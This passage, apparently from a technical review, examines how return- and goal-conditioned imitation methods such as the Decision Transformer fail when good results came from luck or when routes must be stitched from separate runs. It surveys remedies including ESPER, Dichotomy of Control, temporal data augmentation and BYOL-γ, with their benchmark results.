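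For the robot with adjustable effort, continuing such a trend can also lead to a higher return. Its effort rises in proportion to the requested return, and its return rises in proportion to its effort. If both relationships hold beyond the data, a network that keeps raising effort in proportion to the request will deliver the requested return. But in the four-state world of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, continuing the trend leads to the bad first move.

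A return higher than any in the data may also require an action that no recorded agent took. In a small experiment in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), the Decision Transformer had difficulty choosing such actions without a Q-function.

### An experiment that could decide the question

The missing evidence is a test that requests a range of returns, including some that are known to be achievable but are higher than any in the training data. Researchers could take a near-deterministic task with recorded runs of varying quality, delete every run above some cut-off, train on the rest and then request the deleted returns. The deleted runs prove that those returns are achievable and contain the actions that achieve them, so a failure would be informative too. The requests should range from the lowest recorded return to well beyond the best deleted one,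 because a single target can't distinguish a model that responds to the request from one that delivers the same return whatever is requested.

The same plot should include two models without a target, one that imitates all the remaining runs and one that imitates the best 10%. If the conditioned model only matches them above the cut-off, the request adds nothing there. If its return keeps rising with the request while theirs stays flat, it has generalised from the relationship between returns and actions. Each model needs to be trained many times. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the Decision Transformer's scores on Hopper's training history had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is larger than most of the effects in dispute.

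The researchers would also have to vary how the deleted high-return runs differ from the runs that remain. In one dataset the difference could be only of degree, such as a faster version of the same gait, while in another the deleted runs could use a different gait. If the network succeeded on the first and failed on the second, that would mean it can extend a pattern in its data but cannot produce behaviour that the pattern does not contain.

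## What happens when good results in the data came from luck?

A return that occurs in the data can also be hard to achieve if the runs that earned it were lucky. Suppose a recorded agent takes a bad gamble and wins. Relabelling labels the gamble as a correct example of how to earn that return, although an agent that copies it will usually lose.

### A gamble that more data does not fix

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with one decision and three actions. The safe action always gives 1 point. A small gamble gives 1 point half the time and otherwise loses about 6, so it averages −2.5. A large gamble averages −5. The data came from an agent that chose among the three at random.

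An operator asks for 1 point. Out of every 300 recorded runs, 100 took the safe action and earned 1, and 50 took the small gamble and earned 1. A third of the runs with this label therefore gambled, and the ideal model gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The operator's request was reasonable, since half of all recorded runs earned exactly 1 point and the safe action would earn that every time.

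More recordings do not help, because they leave the proportions unchanged and only bring the network closer to gambling exactly a third of the time. Every other return in the data came from a gamble, so requesting one of those makes the model gamble every time. Conditioning improves on the recorded agent, which averaged −2.17, but no target return gives the model a positive average.

In a longer task, a lost gamble would also raise later targets, because the procedure subtracts each reward from the target. If the operator asked for 2 points over two rounds and the model lost 6 in the first, the target for the second round would be 8.

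### Evidence and control

A label of 1 point is evidence about which action the agent took and also about how the gamble turned out. Bayes' rule applies to the environment's response just as it does to the agent's choice. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Among the recorded runs that went on to earn g, this probability becomes

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s, a, s′) / P(g | s, a)

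For a win on the small gamble with a return of 1, this gives 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, so the gamble always wins in the runs that the model imitates. As Russo puts it, successful runs are selected for "lucky draws" from the environment as well as for their actions, and imitating the actions cannot re-create the luck. When the model gambles, it still wins only half the time.

Paster and colleagues turn this into a general test. They call a target consistently achievable if the ideal model, which receives the whole history of the run, achieves it every time. They prove that a target found in the data is consistently achievable if and only if, after any history of states and actions, the next state has the same probabilities in the runs that achieved the target as in all the recorded runs. The target can be a return, a final state or anything else computed from a run.

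The "if" half extends the earlier proof for deterministic environments. Training makes the model's action probabilities match those of the recorded runs that achieved the target. If the environment's probabilities are also the same whether or not we condition on the target, the model reproduces those runs in their original proportions and so always achieves the target. Deterministic environments always meet this requirement, since each action has only one possible result.

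The "only if" half is too strong. In one small game, a coin toss after the opening move puts the player in an easy position or a hard one, and each position has one winning move. The recorded player chose that move 90% of the time in the easy position and 10% of the time in the hard one. Nine out of ten recorded wins therefore came from the easy position, so conditioning on a win raises the probability of the easy position from 50% to 90%. Yet a model asked for a win plays the winning move in both positions and wins every time.

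It is enough to meet a weaker condition, that conditioning on the target never rules out an event that could otherwise happen. Some recorded wins came from the hard position, so the model has examples to follow there. But no run labeled 1 contains a lost gamble, and no later move in that task could make up for one.

The stricter condition still matters when data are limited. In deterministic worlds, Russo's bound on the loss from imperfect training is √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess prediction loss over a whole run. In stochastic worlds it becomes √(MΔ/2), where M is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the conditioned model visits a state to how often the successful recorded runs did. (Russo's main text inverts this ratio, but the proof uses the version given here.) In the coin-toss game, the model reaches the hard position in half of its runs, but only a tenth of the recorded wins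 passed through it, so M is 5 and the bound is more than twice as large. M can be large because successful runs contain few examples of how to recover from bad luck.

### When a little randomness is enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two environments in which rare chance events make the policy perform badly. Each has a single decision between two actions and a small amount of randomness, ε, set here to 0.01.

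In one example environment, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The agent that generated the training data took each action half the time. If an operator requests a return of 1, the highest in the data, the model always gambles, because only winning gambles have that label. Its average return is then 0.01. If the operator requests 0.99, the model always takes the safe action and its return is 99 times as high.

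When good results in the data came from luck, sometimes no target return will make a return-conditioned model choose well. Suppose the only possible returns are 0 and 1. A good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad one with probability 0.01, but the recorded agent took the good action only 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 recorded runs, 100 took the good action, and 99 of them returned 1. The other 9,900 took the bad action, and 99 of those also returned 1. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.99. A model asked for 0 almost always takes the bad action.

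Repeating the procedure with new runs would have opposite effects in these two worlds. Where the good action was rare, the updated agent takes each action half the time, so 99 out of every 100 of its wins come from the good action, and after a second update it chooses that action 99% of the time. Where the safe action returns 0.99, further requests for 1 keep the model gambling forever, because repeated conditioning moves towards the policy with the best chance of getting exactly the requested return, and the safe action never returns 1. In Paster and colleagues' task, repeated requests for 1 would help, because the safe action returns 1 more often than the gamble does. The chance of gambling would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9.

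Lucky results in the training data can weaken a model's tendency to choose the right action, or they can make it favor the wrong one. New runs can fix only the first problem.

In a nearly deterministic environment, however, the small amount of randomness lowers the success rate only slightly. Štrupl and colleagues proved this in 2025 for any finite number of training rounds. For an unlimited number, they proved it in two special cases, including when the deterministic environment has only one optimal policy. They also proved it in general for a modified procedure that mixes every updated policy with random actions. This procedure resembles the Online Decision Transformer, a version of the Decision Transformer that keeps training on new runs and rewards the policy for varying its actions.

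This does not conflict with the two worlds above, where the share of recorded runs that earn the requested return of 1 falls towards zero as the randomness shrinks. If the requested return instead keeps a fixed probability in the data, the alignment theorem's bound on the loss goes to zero along with ε. The result depends on how often skill produces the requested return compared with how often chance does. In a nearly deterministic world, skill usually produces ordinary returns more often than chance does, but this is not true of returns that only a rare accident can produce.

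### How high should the request be?

Operators often request a return equal to or above the best in the data. In a stochastic environment, the best runs tend to be the luckiest. Russo studies this with return thresholding, which counts a run as successful if its return exceeds a chosen threshold. Filtered behaviour cloning, which keeps the best 10% of runs, works almost the same way.

His example is a slot machine with 100 arms, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One arm is reliable: it averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The other 99 are volatile. They average 0.5, but most of their payments are near 0 or near 1. The recorded agent pulls every arm equally often and averages 0.504. The volatile arms differ in how extreme their payments are, but it is possible to calculate the effect of each threshold approximately by giving all of them the middle setting in Russo's range:

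| What counts as success | Reliable arm succeeds | Volatile arm succeeds | Reliable arm's share after one update | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance equal to the reward | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Reward above 0.85 | 80% | 25% | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.97 | 11% | 11% | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

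The first row uses Russo's faithful labels, which preserve the original objective. A threshold of 0.85 gives 2.7 times the gain because it separates the arms more sharply. But above about 0.97, a volatile arm is more likely to succeed than the reliable one, and the update makes the policy worse than the recorded agent.

Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. At any state, the gain from a threshold divided by the gain from the faithful labels equals

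√(action-influence under the threshold / action-influence under the faithful labels) × correlation

The correlation between the actions' advantages under the two definitions of success ranges from −1 to 1. A higher threshold can increase the first factor because it makes success depend more on the choice of arm. Once the threshold favours arms for their volatility, both the correlation and the gain become negative.

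The loss here is small because the volatile arms are mediocre rather than bad. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, the loss is nearly total because the model, conditioned on a return of 1, takes a gamble that nearly always returns 0. The best threshold depends on the shapes of the reward distributions, and ranking runs by return does not show whether the top runs came from a reliable action or a volatile one.

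### Labels that leave out the luck

To fix this, Paster and colleagues label each run with the average return of runs in which the agent behaved similarly, instead of the return it actually earned. In the gambling task, every small gamble would get the label −2.5, whether it won or lost, and only the safe action would have the label 1. Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's original paper had already suggested using expected returns in stochastic environments.

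In most tasks the recordings do not show which runs represent the same behaviour, so the method has to learn this. Paster and colleagues call it ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations. It has three phases:

1. A network reads each recorded run and assigns it to a cluster. Two further networks use the cluster to make predictions. One predicts the agent's next action, and the other predicts the environment's next state. Training adjusts the clusters so that the action predictor does well and the state predictor does badly.
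2. Another network learns the average return of the runs in each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer or a simple feedforward network trains on the recordings as usual, with the cluster's average return as the label.

The competition in the first phase stops the clusters from separating runs by luck. If one cluster contained only winning gambles, the state predictor could use it to predict a win. Training penalises that, which pushes wins and losses into the same cluster. This penalty alone would allow all runs to share one cluster, so the action predictor is needed to keep different behaviours apart.

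Under the theorem's stricter condition, knowing a run's cluster does not change the environment's probabilities, so each cluster contains good and bad luck in the usual proportions. The cluster's average return is then what the same behaviour would earn on average if the model repeated it.

ESPER generalises the original method. In a deterministic environment, the clusters don't improve the state predictor's predictions, so each run can have its own cluster, labelled with its actual return. On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, where luck plays little part, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer averaged 62.7.

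### Tests with games of chance

Most standard benchmarks conceal the problem, because the D4RL robots and the Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. Paster and colleagues therefore built three stochastic tasks:

- Gambling is the three-action task above, with 100,000 recorded steps of random choices.
- Connect Four is a board game in which two players drop tiles into columns, and the first to line up four wins. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a tile in the rightmost column when it should. Half of the recorded games, which total a million steps, come from a nearly perfect player. The other half come from a player that always stacks tiles in the rightmost column and hopes the opponent won't block.
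- 2048 is a sliding puzzle in which equal tiles merge into larger ones and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. The agent earns 1 for making a tile of 128 and nothing otherwise. The recordings contain 5 million steps from a random player and a trained expert.

They compared ESPER with the value-based method CQL and with ordinary return conditioning, which used the same transformer as ESPER. For ESPER and return conditioning, they report the best result over a range of targets. The highest possible score is 1.

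| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 in the table, at most 0.2 in the text | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

On Gambling, return conditioning scored −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs, which is consistent with the calculated −0.17. CQL easily found the safe action because it estimates each action's average return, which includes the lost gambles.

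The Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent scores for return conditioning. The score in the main table is 0.8, a win rate of about 90%, but the text says the method can achieve at most 0.2, a win rate of 60%. An appendix lists 0.24 for a version with a small feedforward network instead of a transformer, so the text may describe that version or an earlier experiment. The discrepancy affects the ranking, since 0.8 is better than CQL's score and 0.2 is much worse.

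If the careful player won every recorded game and the gambler won 20% of theirs, one recorded win in six would come from the gambler. This rough calculation suggests that an ideal model, copying the two styles in that proportion, would average about 0.73, which is closer to the figure in the table. A real network could do worse, so this does not settle the question. ESPER scored 0.99, higher than either figure.

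In the game 2048, Paster and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Going from 5% of the recordings to all 5 million steps made no difference to return conditioning, but it brought ESPER's results closer to the requested ones. On the nearly deterministic Atari games, a larger dataset raised the Decision Transformer's scores substantially. More data can correct a network's errors in approximating the ideal return-conditioned policy, but in 2048 that policy includes bad moves from lucky games.

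ESPER also followed its targets better. It could win or lose at Connect Four on request, and it won between 30% and 80% of its 2048 games depending on the target. When Paster and colleagues trained ESPER on Gambling with various settings, the versions whose clusters helped the state predictor scored worse, as the theory implies.

These are small tasks that the researchers designed to expose the weakness, with three training runs each. They show that the failure occurs in real networks, but don't establish how much luck affects the results in practical datasets. Paster and colleagues expect the problem to matter in conversation, driving and unfamiliar environments, where the agent can't predict other people's behaviour or hidden facts.

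ESPER needs a reasonably accurate state predictor, and its competing networks can be sensitive to training settings. Different training runs can also divide the same recordings into different clusters, which affects final performance.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) start from a similar gamble, where one action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and another always gives 10. A model asked for 100 takes the gamble and gets 1 on average. They object that ESPER still uses a return as its label, because two very different strategies can have the same average return, and a model asked for that return then mixes them. They also point out that ESPER allows for luck in the next state but not in the reward.

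Their method drops the return as an input. A network reads a recorded run and produces a code z that summarises its future, and the policy learns to predict each action from the history and z. The code may contain information about the agent's later actions. It may not contain any information about a reward or a next state beyond what the history and the current action already reveal. In symbols, at every step

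MI(reward; z | history, state, action) = 0 and MI(next state; z | history, state, action) = 0

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

To enforce this, another network is trained to identify which reward and next state followed a given step, among alternatives drawn at random from the data. If z makes this easier, z contains information about luck, and training penalises z for this. In the example, z can represent "took the gamble" but not "took the gamble and won".

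Earlier methods that summarised the future also limited the information in the code, but only its total amount. According to Yang and colleagues, a tight limit removes information about the agent's actions, so the code no longer distinguishes different behaviours, while a loose limit lets in information about luck.

Users cannot enter a desired score into such a model, because z is a code that only the networks use. At test time, the procedure samples many values of z from a learned distribution, and a value network trained on the returns of recorded runs predicts the average return for each. The procedure then gives the policy the value of z with the highest prediction and keeps it for the whole run. In the example, it compares predicted returns of 1 and 10 and selects the code for the safe action. This is a simple form of search with a learned value function, though that function is trained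 on complete returns, without bootstrapping.

Yang and colleagues prove that the return their policy achieves matches the return predicted from its latent code. They report that it performs significantly better than the Decision Transformer on tasks with highly random rewards and transitions.

Yang and colleagues also constructed a counterexample to the first version of Paster and colleagues' theorem, which required the label to be independent of luck given only the latest state and action. The corrected theorem requires independence given the whole history, and a policy with memory. In their experiments, Paster and colleagues found that the simpler version, with a memoryless policy, still worked well.

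### The same problem in control as inference

Researchers in a neighbouring field, control as inference, had met this problem before anyone trained a Decision Transformer. They choose actions by inferring what an agent probably did, given that it behaved optimally. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews this work, which goes back at least to 2008.

The approach adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, which marks the step as optimal with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. (Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, and subtracting a constant from them can ensure that.) Conditioning on every step being optimal gives

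probability of a run ∝ probability of the environment's responses × exp(total reward)

In a deterministic environment, every feasible run has the same first factor, so the run with the highest total reward is the most probable, and probability falls exponentially as total reward decreases. This formula gives every feasible run some weight, whereas return conditioning keeps only the runs with a given return.

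Levine calculates the conditioned policy by working backwards from the end, as dynamic programming does. In a deterministic environment, this gives the usual Q(s, a) = r + V(s′). In a stochastic one, the same calculation gives

Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where E is the average over possible next states. The exponential lets one very good outcome dominate the average, however unlikely it is. Applied to the example of Yang and colleagues, the formula values the gamble at log(0.01 × e^100 + 0.99 × e^0), or about 95.4, compared with 10 for the safe action. The gamble's true average is 1. Even if the chance of winning were one in a million, the formula would still value it at about 86. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking, and considers the basic model poorly suited to stochastic environments.

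The cause is the same as in return conditioning. Asking what happened, given that everything went optimally, changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of the actions. Levine's remedy uses variational inference, a technique that searches for the closest match to a distribution within a restricted family. Here the restriction keeps the environment's probabilities at their true values, so only the actions can adapt to the condition. The formula then becomes

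Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)]

which values the gamble at 1 and the safe action at 10. This is the ordinary backward calculation of dynamic programming, except that V averages over actions in a way that favours the best ones instead of taking a strict maximum. Russo notes that practical algorithms based on this correction, such as Soft Actor-Critic, solve the resulting problem by dynamic programming or by improving a policy step by step.

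## Can a model reach a goal from a start never paired with it?

Conditioning can also fail when every move has a predictable result. Suppose the start and the goal each appear in many recorded runs, but no run goes from that start to that goal. A model then has no example of the full route, so it has to join parts of separate runs to get there, which is called stitching.

### Two routes through a crossing

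Suppose a warehouse has a crossing, W, with A to its south, C to its north, D to its west and B to its east. (These letters have nothing to do with the nine-square maze.) One robot always drives north from A through W to C. Another always drives east from D through W to B. Labelling each step with every place the robot went on to reach gives six training examples:

| Robot's position | Goal | Recorded move |
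|---|---|---|
| A | W | north |
| A | C | north |
| W | C | north |
| D | W | east |
| D | B | east |
| W | B | east |

An operator now asks a robot at A to go to B. The recordings contain both moves it needs, north to W and then east. But the training objective has no term with A as the state and B as the goal. So, as with unseen returns, the network's output for this request does not affect the training score.

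At least two simple rules fit all six rows. One is to go north from A, go east from D, and use the goal only at W, which takes a robot from A to B. The other is to go east whenever the goal is B, which sends a robot starting at A into the shelves.

Dynamic programming avoids the problem because it can evaluate any recorded step against any goal, even one that the step's own run never reached. A recorded step leads from A to W, and B is one move from W, so B is two moves from A and the first move is north.

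In *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) use a five-state world with this layout to prove that even unlimited data may not contain the missing pair. They compare the recorded robots with a single blended policy, which chooses moves at each state in the same proportions as the robots did there. The blended policy visits each state as often as the two robots did overall, but at W it goes north half the time and east half the time, so half of its runs from A reach B. The recorded robots never go from A to B, and a million more recordings of them would only repeat the same six rows.

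Ghugare and colleagues separate several abilities that the word "stitching" covers: picking out a good route that is rare in the data, evaluating and repeatedly improving on policies other than the recorded one, and finding a path between two states that no run connects. They study only the last, which they call combinatorial generalisation. They measure it by comparing a model's success on journeys the blended policy could make with its success on journeys within single runs.

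### When the request is a return

Requests for a return can fail in the same way, as in the three-state world of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. An agent starting at s0 can earn a return of 1 by going through s2, but the agent never earned it in the recorded runs from s0. In those runs, it moves to s2 half the time and always takes the worthless action there. It takes the rewarding action at s2 only in runs that started at s1.

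More runs would not help, because the ideal policy would still be undefined at s0 for a target of 1. It is defined for a target of 0, and with that target the model moves to s2 half the time. The target is still 0 at s2, so the model then takes the action that earns nothing. It could earn the point only if the operator started with a target of 0 and raised it to 1 at s2, and even then it would succeed only half the time. The standard procedure never raises the target this way, because it changes the target only by subtracting rewards.

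Liu and colleagues' method, which requests the highest recorded return from each new state, would make the switch and succeed half the time. Their relabelled version would succeed every time because it labels the step from s0 to s2 with a 1. A Decision Transformer would fail even with the switch because its input includes the start at s0, and no recorded run from s0 earned any reward.

A network might still extrapolate to the right answer. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues added a wall to their point-mass world and used the sparse reward. In their easier dataset, some runs start at the test position and move upwards, while others start on the left and move to the goal. The RvS network did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it reproduced the recorded runs from the test position, all of which continued to the top.

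The harder dataset adds runs that go right from the test position, which makes right the most common first move. On this data, RvS did no better than imitating the best runs. Its earlier success had come from copying the usual first moves, regardless of the requested return, until it reached a place where the return did select the correct action. TD3+BC, which also stays close to the recorded actions, struggled on the harder data too.

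### Checking that a pair is really new

The founding papers' best evidence for stitching was the AntMaze result of Emmons and colleagues' goal-conditioned network. But Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs tested in D4RL's mazes already occur within single training runs. The recorded agent started from one region and walked to one of several goal regions, and the tests use similar regions, so a model can get a high score without stitching.

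The recordings also make it easy for a network to ignore the goal. In the top row of the smallest maze, the D4RL agent always moves right, so a network that learns to go right in that row will often be correct.

Ghugare and colleagues recorded new data in the same mazes, with a rolling ball and with the four-legged ant. Each recorded policy travelled between random points in its own part of the maze, so the data included movement in both directions along the same corridor. The parts overlapped only slightly. The tests required travelling from one part to another, and goal-conditioned versions of RvS and the Decision Transformer struggled.

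Giving the Decision Transformer ten times as much data on the ball mazes (10 million steps) barely improved its success rate. Adding layers had no effect. The warehouse example would lead us to expect both results, since neither change adds a term for the missing pair.

The success rates were low but not zero, and small experiments suggest why. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers on a five-state world like the warehouse. The three that made the unseen journey had learned to choose the first move from the position alone, while the seven that failed had learned to choose it from the goal alone. To confirm this, the researchers changed the input that each network appeared to ignore, and its output stayed the same.

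They then changed the recordings so that the correct first move depended on the goal, and all ten models failed. In a seven-state world, a similar change reduced the success rate from ten out of ten to zero. A model can therefore reach a goal never paired with its start because a shortcut in its data happens to lead there, and a benchmark score cannot distinguish this from learning how the parts of the route connect.

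### Generating the missing examples

If the training data lack the pair A and B, one remedy is to create it. The method of Ghugare and colleagues, temporal data augmentation, changes the goals and leaves the states and actions alone:

1. Before training, group all recorded states into clusters by how close they are.
2. Take an ordinary training example, such as "at A, goal W, go north".
3. Pick another state from the goal's cluster. Near W, this might come from the run between D and B.
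4. Follow that second run forward, pick a later state, such as B, and make it the new goal.

The result is the example "at A, goal B, go north", which no recording contained. The procedure changes the goal this way in half of the examples and leaves the rest unchanged. It adds about five lines of code and needs no value function.

The augmentation improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer on five of six maze tasks. In the four tasks where the model receives only images, it improved RvS on all of them and the Decision Transformer on three. The largest improvement across all ten tasks was a factor of 2.5. One of the image tasks has two keys, each worth 1 point, but every recorded run collects only one. When the operator requested 2 points, which is achievable but higher than any return in the data, RvS came closer to that score with augmentation than without.

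The method depends on how it measures closeness. Two points on either side of a thin wall are close in a straight line, but the robot may have to travel far to get from one to the other, so grouping them could create an example that sends it the wrong way. Ghugare and colleagues prove that the new examples are approximately right if nearby states are about equally easy to reach, which isn't true across a thin wall. Straight-line distance still worked on most of their tasks, even when measured between images.

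The proof also covers only one replacement, which connects two runs. A path that needs pieces of five runs would take several replacements in a row, and each could add an error.

### Does stitching need temporal-difference learning?

Temporal-difference learning is the form of dynamic programming that bootstraps from sampled steps. Monte Carlo learning instead trains value estimates on what happened in the rest of the run. Like a conditioned model, it gets its labels from whole runs, so by the reasoning above it should not be able to stitch.

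Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested this with agents that collect their own data as they learn. Each agent tends to choose the actions rated highest by its critic, a network that estimates how useful an action is for reaching a goal. The results bear on whether labels from whole runs can support stitching, but not directly on imitation, which these agents do not use.

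In these tasks, an agent picks up boxes on a grid and carries them to target squares. The first task divides the grid into quarters. During training, all the boxes start in one quarter and the targets are in an adjacent one. In the test, the targets are in the diagonally opposite quarter, so the agent has to combine two transfers of the kind it saw in training.

With one box, a deep Q-network (DQN) trained with temporal-difference learning succeeded almost every time in both training and testing. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) and C-learning, did much worse in testing than in training. But DQN's test performance also fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching zero with four.

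Many of these failures occurred because the agent moved one box on before it had carried every box to the adjacent quarter. The boxes were then spread over three quarters, an arrangement that training never produced. Counting the possible arrangements suggests that this problem grows quickly with the number of boxes. Suppose the training agent on the 6 × 6 board only ever leaves boxes in the two adjacent quarters it is working between. Training can then cover all 36 arrangements of one box, but only 74% of the possible arrangements of two boxes, 41% of three and 20% of four. An agent that explores will cover somewhat more, but the trend is the same.

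In the second task, training always starts with some boxes already on their targets, while the test starts with none on theirs. The agent might learn by moving two boxes out of three and then have to move all three. It has seen every test arrangement during training, and only the pairing with the goal is new. CRL coped with four boxes even when training had required it to move only three. In the three-box version, Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared temporal-difference and Monte Carlo versions of the same methods. All of them came close to their training performance except the Monte Carlo DQN, which did badly overall.

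Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that temporal-difference learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for stitching. Their first task is good evidence that it is not sufficient. The evidence that it is not necessary comes from the second task, where the comparison is less clean. With DQN, the temporal-difference version did clearly better than the Monte Carlo one, a difference they attribute to poor exploration. The task also controls only the goals that the agent receives. While exploring, the agent may sometimes have moved all three boxes by accident, and relabelling such a run would supply an example of the kind the test is meant to withhold.

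A larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of learning. The standard critic had two layers of 256 units, and the larger one had eight layers of 1,024. Because depth and width increased together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth. It also used only the second task, so it is not known whether a larger critic would fix the failures with four boxes in the first task.

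Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the Monte Carlo methods stitch implicitly, through their learned representations. CRL's design offers a plausible mechanism. Its critic maps the state and action to one vector, or list of numbers, and the goal to another, then scores the goal by the distance between them. By the triangle inequality, if training places W close to A and B close to W, then B cannot be very far from A, even if no run contains both. This constraint is only approximate, because W has one vector as a state and another as a goal. A network that receives the state and goal side by side has no such constraint.

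### Representations that place connected states together

Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, try to give imitation a similar advantage. A single encoder network turns both the current state and the goal into vectors, and the policy chooses an action from the two. If the vectors for B and W are alike, a request to go from A to B resembles a request to go from A to W, a journey that is in the recordings and starts with a move north.

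BYOL-γ, named after the image-learning technique Bootstrap Your Own Latent, produces such vectors by adding a second training objective to ordinary imitation. It takes a state and a randomly chosen later state from the same run, and trains a small network to predict the later state's vector from the earlier state's vector and the action. In mazes where the model receives the robot's position and joint angles, the later state is 100 steps ahead on average. The method also trains a version of this prediction that runs backwards in time. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every state the same vector, but the imitation objective prevents this because the policy could not then choose good actions.

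Lawson and colleagues prove that, in a small world with one recorded policy and some symmetry conditions, this objective approximates the successor representation, a table of how often and how soon the policy goes from each state to every other. With several recorded policies, it approximates a mixture of their tables. In the warehouse, A's vector predicts W's and W's predicts B's, but no run trains A's vector to predict B's directly.

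An earlier alternative, contrastive training, pulls together the vectors of states from the same run and pushes apart those of states drawn at random. It therefore treats some connected places, such as A and B, as unrelated because they never share a run. A temporal-difference objective, TD-SR, in principle avoids both drawbacks because it can pass information between runs.

Lawson and colleagues tested all three on OGBench, a public benchmark of recordings for goal-reaching. In its stitching mazes, each training run covers at most four cells, while the test journeys are longer. The table gives the percentage of journeys completed:

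| Task | Plain imitation | With contrastive training | With BYOL-γ | With TD-SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 45 | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| Ant, large maze | 3 | 11 | 19 | 23 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 45 | 51 | 42 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Ant with a football | 24 | 14 | 25 | 22 |
| Ant, medium maze, from images | 67 | 52 | 68 | 49 |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 24 | 17 | 26 | 29 |

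On the first five tasks, BYOL-γ averaged 33, TD-SR 32 and plain imitation 21, so BYOL-γ matched TD-SR's temporal-difference objective without bootstrapping. Four value-based methods from the benchmark averaged between 10 and 21 on the same tasks, so dynamic programming does not guarantee good stitching in practice. However, a method that combines learned values with intermediate goals reached 67 on the ant's large maze.

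The comparison favours the new methods somewhat, because Lawson and colleagues tried four weights for the added objective on each task and reported the best result. The gains on the mazes without images are still large compared with the variation between training runs, which is mostly around five points.

The image results are harder to interpret because BYOL-γ differs from plain imitation in more than its added objective. The two score about the same in the medium maze, 68 against 67. But plain imitation combines the images of the state and goal before processing them, while BYOL-γ encodes each separately. When Lawson and colleagues trained an imitation model with separate encoding and no added objective, it scored 37 in the medium maze and 4 in the large one, so separate encoding did serious harm and the added objective made up for it.

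Performance also depends on how far ahead the network predicts. When Lawson and colleagues made it predict only the next state, the average over seven tasks fell from 33 to 24, with the largest drop for the humanoid. Removing the backward prediction made no difference on average. The methods whose vectors best reflected walking distances in the mazes also had the highest success rates. This supports the idea behind the method, but a correlation across a few methods is limited evidence.

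Imitation can also use two policies, one that proposes a place to reach in 25 steps and another that moves towards it. Adding BYOL-γ to such a pair raised the ant's score in the large maze from 11 to 29, and the humanoid's in the medium maze from 35 to 61.

Lawson and colleagues placed goals at increasing distances along the shortest route, and every method's success declined once the goal was more than four cells away, the farthest a training run can cover. BYOL-γ's success declined most slowly. In the largest mazes, where a route can require joining pieces of about eight training runs, no method reached the distant goals.

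### Goals that no run visited

All these experiments use goals within the area that the training data cover. Goals that no run reached are harder, and none of the remedies above is designed for them. Augmentation picks its new goals from recorded states, and self-prediction trains the encoder only on recorded states. Temporal-difference learning can carry information about a goal back through many runs, but only if some recorded step reaches that goal.

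Whether a network can respond sensibly then depends on how the operator describes the goal. Suppose no robot in the nine-square maze ever entered C. If each square has an arbitrary label, nothing connects C to the squares around it, and the network's output for that goal is a guess. If the goal is a pair of coordinates, the network may have learned to move right for goals further to the right, a pattern that also applies to C. It would respond the same way to coordinates inside a wall, because the recordings give it no way to tell an unvisited place from an impossible one.

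For a robot with many joints, almost every goal is strictly new because no two recorded states match exactly, so it is more useful to measure how far a goal lies from the nearest recorded state. A clean test would delete every run that enters some region of a maze, train on the rest, and request goals progressively deeper inside that region. The closest evidence comes from the box-carrying agents, whose success fell to zero as unfamiliar arrangements became common, but in that case the agent's current state was unfamiliar and the goal was familiar.

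### Which ingredient makes the difference

In these experiments, the amount of data mattered much less than which states and goals training brought together. The evidence on network size seems to conflict, since extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer of Ghugare and colleagues, while a larger critic helped every kind of agent that Bortkiewicz and colleagues tried. But the two studies differed in almost everything else. The transformer imitated fixed recordings and had to make journeys that its training objective did not determine. The critics learned to estimate values from data that the agents kept collecting, and the agents faced the easier of the two box tasks, where every arrangement was familiar.

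One possible explanation for both results is that a larger network can make better use of a training objective that connects states across runs, directly or through the geometry of its vectors, but does not create the connection itself. BYOL-γ supports this because it improves imitation by changing what the encoder learns from the same recordings. However, no experiment here varied the size of an imitation network with and without such an objective.

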